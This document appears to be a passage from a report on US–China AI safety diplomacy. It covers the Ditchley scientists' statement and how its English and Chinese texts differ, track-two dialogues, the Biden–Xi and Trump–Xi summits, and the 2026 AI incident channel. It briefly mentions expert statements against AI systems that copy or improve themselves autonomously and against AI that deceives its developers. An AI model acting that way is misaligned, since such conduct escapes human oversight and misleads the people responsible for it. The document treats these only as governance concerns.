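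This was the most demanding proposal because adequate safety, as the signatories acknowledged, would take "immense research progress". If nobody yet knew how to prove that an advanced system was safe, a strict regulator would have had to stop the most advanced training runs until someone found out. The rule would have changed little under a lenient regulator, who could have accepted much weaker evidence. The signatories did not say what evidence should count.

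Finally, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The one-third minimum would be hard to enforce, because a company could relabel much of its ordinary work as safety research.

The Asia Business Daily gave the share as 30 per cent in its article on Geneva. It also reported a call for international regulatory bodies, whereas the signatories had asked for an "international coordination process". Readers can correct these small errors from the statement, but the Geneva meetings left no public text against which to check the article's account of them.

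### Where the English and Chinese texts differ

CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, and several differences between the two versions change the meaning. Tsinghua AIR called the English text the original, so the differences probably arose in translation.

| Subject | English text | Chinese text, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in the coming decades | AI "may" pose one | AI "will" pose one |
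| Proof that a system will not cross red lines | Developers "should" demonstrate this to regulators' satisfaction | Developers "must" prove this in order to obtain regulators' approval |
| AI safety | A global public good | A common interest of the whole world |
| Alignment | Systems must be "demonstrably" aligned with their designer's intent and with appropriate norms and values | Systems must be "clearly" aligned with their designers' intent, social norms and values |

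The second difference matters most in practice. A reader of the English text could imagine a regulator who reviews the evidence and objects if it is poor, while the Chinese text describes something closer to a licence that a developer needs before going ahead. The first difference turns a possibility into a prediction, so a Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that Yao and his colleagues were more certain of catastrophe than Bengio and Russell, although all of them had signed the same document.

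The Chinese text is firmer only in some places. In the English version, developers need to be able to demonstrate that a system is aligned, a requirement that the Chinese word for "clearly" does not convey. "Public good" also supports the call for public funding better than "common interest" does, because in economics it means something that benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it, and so tends to be underfunded.

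Ambiguity in the term "AI safety" was harder to avoid. According to Concordia AI's 2024 report on AI safety in China, the usual Chinese term, *rengong zhineng anquan*, also covers AI security, which means protecting systems from attack and theft. A Chinese reader could therefore take the opening appeal for AI safety research to include work on cybersecurity. The Brookings and CISS teams had given such problems to a working group, but the Ditchley scientists met for only three days and published their text less than two weeks after leaving.

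### How much weight the statement carried

The signatories spoke only for themselves, and none could promise that a frontier company would open its models to auditors or spend a third of its research budget on safety. Their influence depended on their reputations and connections. Yao's was considerable. The Carnegie Endowment later counted him, along with Fu Ying of CISS, among the Chinese experts with strong government and international connections. Sana Khareghani, another signatory, had run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence.

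Officials in both countries soon accepted language close to some of the proposals. Concordia AI recorded that Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross. Two months later China co-sponsored a US-initiated UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which included provisions on testing, risk management and reporting of misuse by third parties. Concordia AI's summary of the resolution mentions no compulsory registration, regulatory approval before release or minimum safety budget. Governments were therefore more willing to endorse the general aims than the measures that would have burdened developers most. Some Chinese experts, however, later discussed minimum funding for safety research.

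None of this proves that officials got their ideas from Ditchley, since many other people were discussing red lines and testing at the time. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, says that statements from track-two meetings such as Ditchley informed later official negotiations. Informing negotiators is a modest achievement, since they can read a statement closely and still reject most of it.

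People who attend unofficial talks may also be too hopeful about what governments will accept. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, polled seven former American officials with experience of government dialogues with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for official talks by importance and chance of progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The track-two participants were more optimistic about nearly everything.

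Kimmel, a former diplomat, found his thirteen respondents through personal contacts and referrals and polled them almost three years after Ditchley, so the result is only suggestive. It is consistent with what happened to the Ditchley statement. When Kimmel combined the scores for importance and feasibility, AI's potential to help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons ranked near the top. The Ditchley signatories had warned of the same danger, but they proposed remedies that went well beyond information sharing, which Kimmel suggested as a starting point.

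### Secret talks or a public statement

Company staff in Geneva could discuss weaknesses in their products without worrying about being quoted the next day. They also knew more than most professors about how their firms trained and tested frontier models. Because the talks were private, outsiders got no list of participants and no agreed text, and cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind.

The Ditchley scientists gave up some of that freedom by publishing a statement. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) supports meetings like theirs because governments define "safety" according to their own political values, while scientists can take some of the politics out of the subject and build a shared understanding of the science. A published statement also reaches people who did not attend, including the developers whom Guest and colleagues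 hoped to reassure. The Geneva talks could reassure only the participants and the people they briefed, at least until the Financial Times found out about the talks.

Neither dialogue is known to have brought together staff from the leading AI companies of both countries in 2023. IDAIS came closer in Beijing in March 2024, when the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed a statement that set specific red lines, including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously. Later IDAIS meetings produced statements on preparing for AI emergencies (Venice, September 2024) and on AI systems that deceive their developers (Shanghai, July 2025).

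The best count of such dialogues is from Concordia AI, which in May 2024 reported eight track 1.5 or track-two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. It found that they had increased in 2023, but only two dealt mainly with frontier AI safety. By September 2026 the total had reached about a dozen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, counts them from 2023. Kimmel cites Concordia AI for the figure of twelve but is less clear about the period.

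These figures include dialogues with Western countries other than the United States. They are also probably counts of series rather than single meetings. The Brookings–CISS dialogue held six rounds between September 2023 and November 2025, IDAIS met four times, and the Geneva group met at least twice. That makes at least twelve meetings, not counting Suzhou or the second military series. The number of dialogues may be higher, because organisers do not announce all of them. The press did not report the Geneva talks, for example, until about six months after the first meeting.

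## How AI reached the Woodside summit, and what came of it

Antony Blinken visited Beijing in June 2023, five months before the Woodside summit. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also went that summer, so ministers were talking again by the time the two governments began preparing for their presidents to meet. During the same months, a former statesman, groups of scientists and the British government each urged governments to address the dangers of AI.

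### From Kissinger's visit to the Bletchley summit

Henry Kissinger reportedly raised AI during his visit to Beijing in July. China's Foreign Ministry (2023) did not mention AI in *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger*, its account of his meeting with Xi on 20 July, which focused on the opening of relations half a century earlier. Xi hoped that Kissinger "and other visionary people of the United States" would help to repair relations, so he evidently valued private intermediaries.

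Kissinger made a public proposal on 13 October in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a Foreign Affairs article written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). They argued that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated models, and that this gave the two countries a short time to agree on guidelines. The United States and the Soviet Union had once found a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states and terrorists, and Kissinger and Allison thought something similar was possible with AI.

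They had little hope for a pause in AI development or a global body to control it. Either would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. The Soviet Union had rejected a 1946 American plan for an international atomic authority that would have required the same. They also acknowledged that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because private companies were developing it, inspectors could not count it as they count missiles, and it was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations.

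Kissinger and Allison therefore made the modest proposal that Biden and Xi talk privately around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in San Francisco in November. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. The presidents would then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others, modelled on track two, to inform their next discussion. Kissinger and Allison were confident this would work because they had already spoken to "key scientists in both governments".

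In October 2023, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals for how countries should govern AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China was the initiative's lead author, according to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). But the Ministry of Science and Technology led the Chinese delegation to the Bletchley summit two weeks later. American officials could not be sure which part of the Chinese government would handle AI talks, and this problem returned when the talks began.

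At Bletchley, on 1–2 November, the United States and China signed a declaration that recognised the promise and risks of frontier AI. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), who attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that China also signed a commitment to test advanced models before release. He appears to have confused the declaration with a separate testing agreement that China did not join. He recalled that participants in the closing session discussed how to engage China on AI policy, and he listed American, European and company leaders in the room but no Chinese official. Even so, both governments had now publicly accepted that frontier AI was a shared danger, which made it easier for them to agree to discuss it.

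### What Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

A press report shortly before the summit predicted that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such pledge, and the report may have described what some officials hoped for. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI. It also announces the return of defence policy talks, meetings on military safety at sea and calls between theatre commanders, but doesn't connect any of them to AI. After the summit, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* still recommended a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons.

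The two governments also described the agreement on talks differently. The White House said the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that they had agreed to "establish China-U.S. government talks on artificial intelligence". In another text, quoted by Brookings, Xinhua listed "establishing a dialogue between governments on artificial intelligence" among the areas in which the leaders would cooperate more.

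In the American text, the talks are meant to reduce risk and cover only advanced systems. The Chinese texts include neither the purpose nor the limit, which left Beijing free to bring up chips or trade. But the Chinese wording is firmer about holding the talks, because the American text only affirms a need for them, and leaders can affirm a need without agreeing to meet it. Biden was plainer than any of these texts when he said that the governments would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues".

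Neither text gave a date, an agenda or a list of participants. The American readout ends with a list of subjects on which officials would continue to consult, which includes agriculture and disability but not AI. Huang and colleagues called the result on AI "modest". They also noted that Xi had pressed Biden to lift export controls, while the White House reported that Biden would keep preventing the use of advanced American technology against US security.

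The presidents therefore did only part of what Kissinger and Allison had asked for. They put AI on the agenda at the time of the APEC meeting, but they left the follow-up to officials and announced no advisory group of scientists.

### How much credit track two deserves

The strongest claim for track two's influence comes from an anonymous participant in the military series that met in Thailand in May 2024. The participant told DefenseScoop that without track-two dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" the leaders delivered at the summit. The subject was so complicated, the participant said, that somebody had to "set the table" and make officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend it to their leaders. Brookings gave a similar account of its dialogue with CISS, saying the teams had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence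 to deal with each other directly on AI and national security.

This is plausible because government departments had been receiving the teams' reports, so officials could already see what a conversation about AI might cover. The US government was also using unofficial contacts at the time, including the retired officers who visited Beijing in early November.

But both accounts come from people with an interest in the dialogues' success, and credit for a presidential agreement is useful to anyone who needs funders and access. The anonymous participant did not name any official who had changed their mind, or any idea that had passed from a meeting into the summit preparations. Brookings was more careful, describing what the teams had intended and then what the presidents had decided, without claiming that one had caused the other.

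The presidents also had many other reasons to discuss AI. ChatGPT had made it a subject of public concern, and the White House had obtained safety pledges from leading companies in July and issued an executive order on AI just before the Bletchley summit. China had written its own governance initiative. Both governments had published plans for AI by 2017, as Brookings pointed out, so neither needed outsiders to tell it that the subject mattered. Both presidents also wanted to steady relations and needed agreements to announce, and talks with no date or agenda were among the easiest to agree on.

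The American government had been willing to talk for some time, and the Pentagon had approached the PLA twice and been rebuffed. Beijing's agreement in 2023 is harder to explain, and it is where track two could have mattered most. Well-connected participants such as Fu Ying and Andrew Yao could have helped to persuade officials, but little is publicly known about how the Chinese leadership decided. China also agreed to less than the Pentagon had wanted, because general talks between governments did not oblige the PLA to discuss anything.

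The White House used the terms "advanced AI systems" and "AI safety", which are more typical of Bletchley and Ditchley than of the older military dialogues. This is a small clue to where the terms came from, because many people were using them by November 2023 and the White House could have picked them up almost anywhere.

The White House did not credit any outside group in its readout, but this proves little because track-two talks are meant to be deniable. The talks probably made the agreement easier to prepare, especially for officials who had never discussed AI with the other side. The evidence does not show that AI would have been missing from the summit without them.

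### Geneva and the nuclear statement of 2024

The governments took six months to hold their first meeting. As it approached, Brookings suggested subjects drawn from its dialogue with CISS. Officials could discuss how to avoid unintended military escalation and how to prevent AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, or the release of dangerous pathogens. They could also agree on a channel for clarifying intentions when a fake video made in one country began to circulate in the other.

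The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a US team of technical experts, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). China's delegation, by contrast, included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

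Outside experts had anticipated these problems. Huang and colleagues had advised Washington to find out which Chinese agency it would be dealing with and what that agency could do. Brookings had warned that without common objectives the channel might become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". It had also advised the Americans not to use the talks to condemn Chinese surveillance, and expected any attempt to settle the chip dispute there to fail. Good advice was available to both governments before Geneva, but it could not help much with the wrong mix of people at the talks.

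Biden and Xi achieved more at their last meeting, in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The press had predicted this a year earlier, along with a pledge on autonomous weapons, which the presidents still did not make. The statement does not cover using AI to warn of an attack or to advise the person who decides.

Of all the official results, this one most resembles something a track-two dialogue had produced. Brookings had reported the same understanding between its team and CISS's seven months earlier. MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either government gave anything up. They think each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. If they are right, track two did not change either country's nuclear policy, but it may have shown officials that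 the other side would accept the statement, which is useful to know before a president proposes it.

### Official talks resume under Trump

The governments did not restart the talks until May 2026, when President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company would not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

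After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

American experts then disagreed about how much to expect from it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones in the United States. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thought the governments could set up a way of managing crises and define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious. They preferred regular exchanges between technical experts about testing and safeguards, with each side acting on what it learned without waiting for concessions.

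Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). He proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). AI had thus moved from the diplomats of 2024 to senior economic officials, who had more authority but no obvious expertise in how models fail.

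Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, sets out the two governments' statements together, and this time the wording is almost the same. The most visible difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both texts give the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". In 2023 the White House had mentioned only risks and safety, so the American agenda had broadened.

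Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify an alert or what each would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

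Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed that the next round of the dialogue was due in November. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to the "competent department", without naming it (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). The round had not taken place by 17 November, and no public report of it seems to have appeared by early December.

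Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose and attack a single target by itself, which is what most of the debate over autonomous weapons is about.

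China's account is different again. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's report of the meeting, write that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but they do not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until China confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American description of the conversation than as the pledge on autonomous weapons the press expected in 2023.

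### The part track two played in 2026

Press accounts of the September agreement trace the incident channel to Bessent's negotiations and credit no unofficial dialogue. Anthropic's announcement had also given both governments an urgent reason to talk, unrelated to track two. Unofficial organisations remained close to the process. In November, for example, Bessent described the new dialogue and the warning channel to members of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had run the Suzhou talks on the digital economy (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). But this briefing does not necessarily mean that he was taking the committee's advice.

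The older dialogues had covered more of what should happen after an alert. For example, the group behind the Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise had drafted standards for investigating accidents. The official channel's public terms cover only the alert itself, and a government that receives one will still have to decide whether to believe it.
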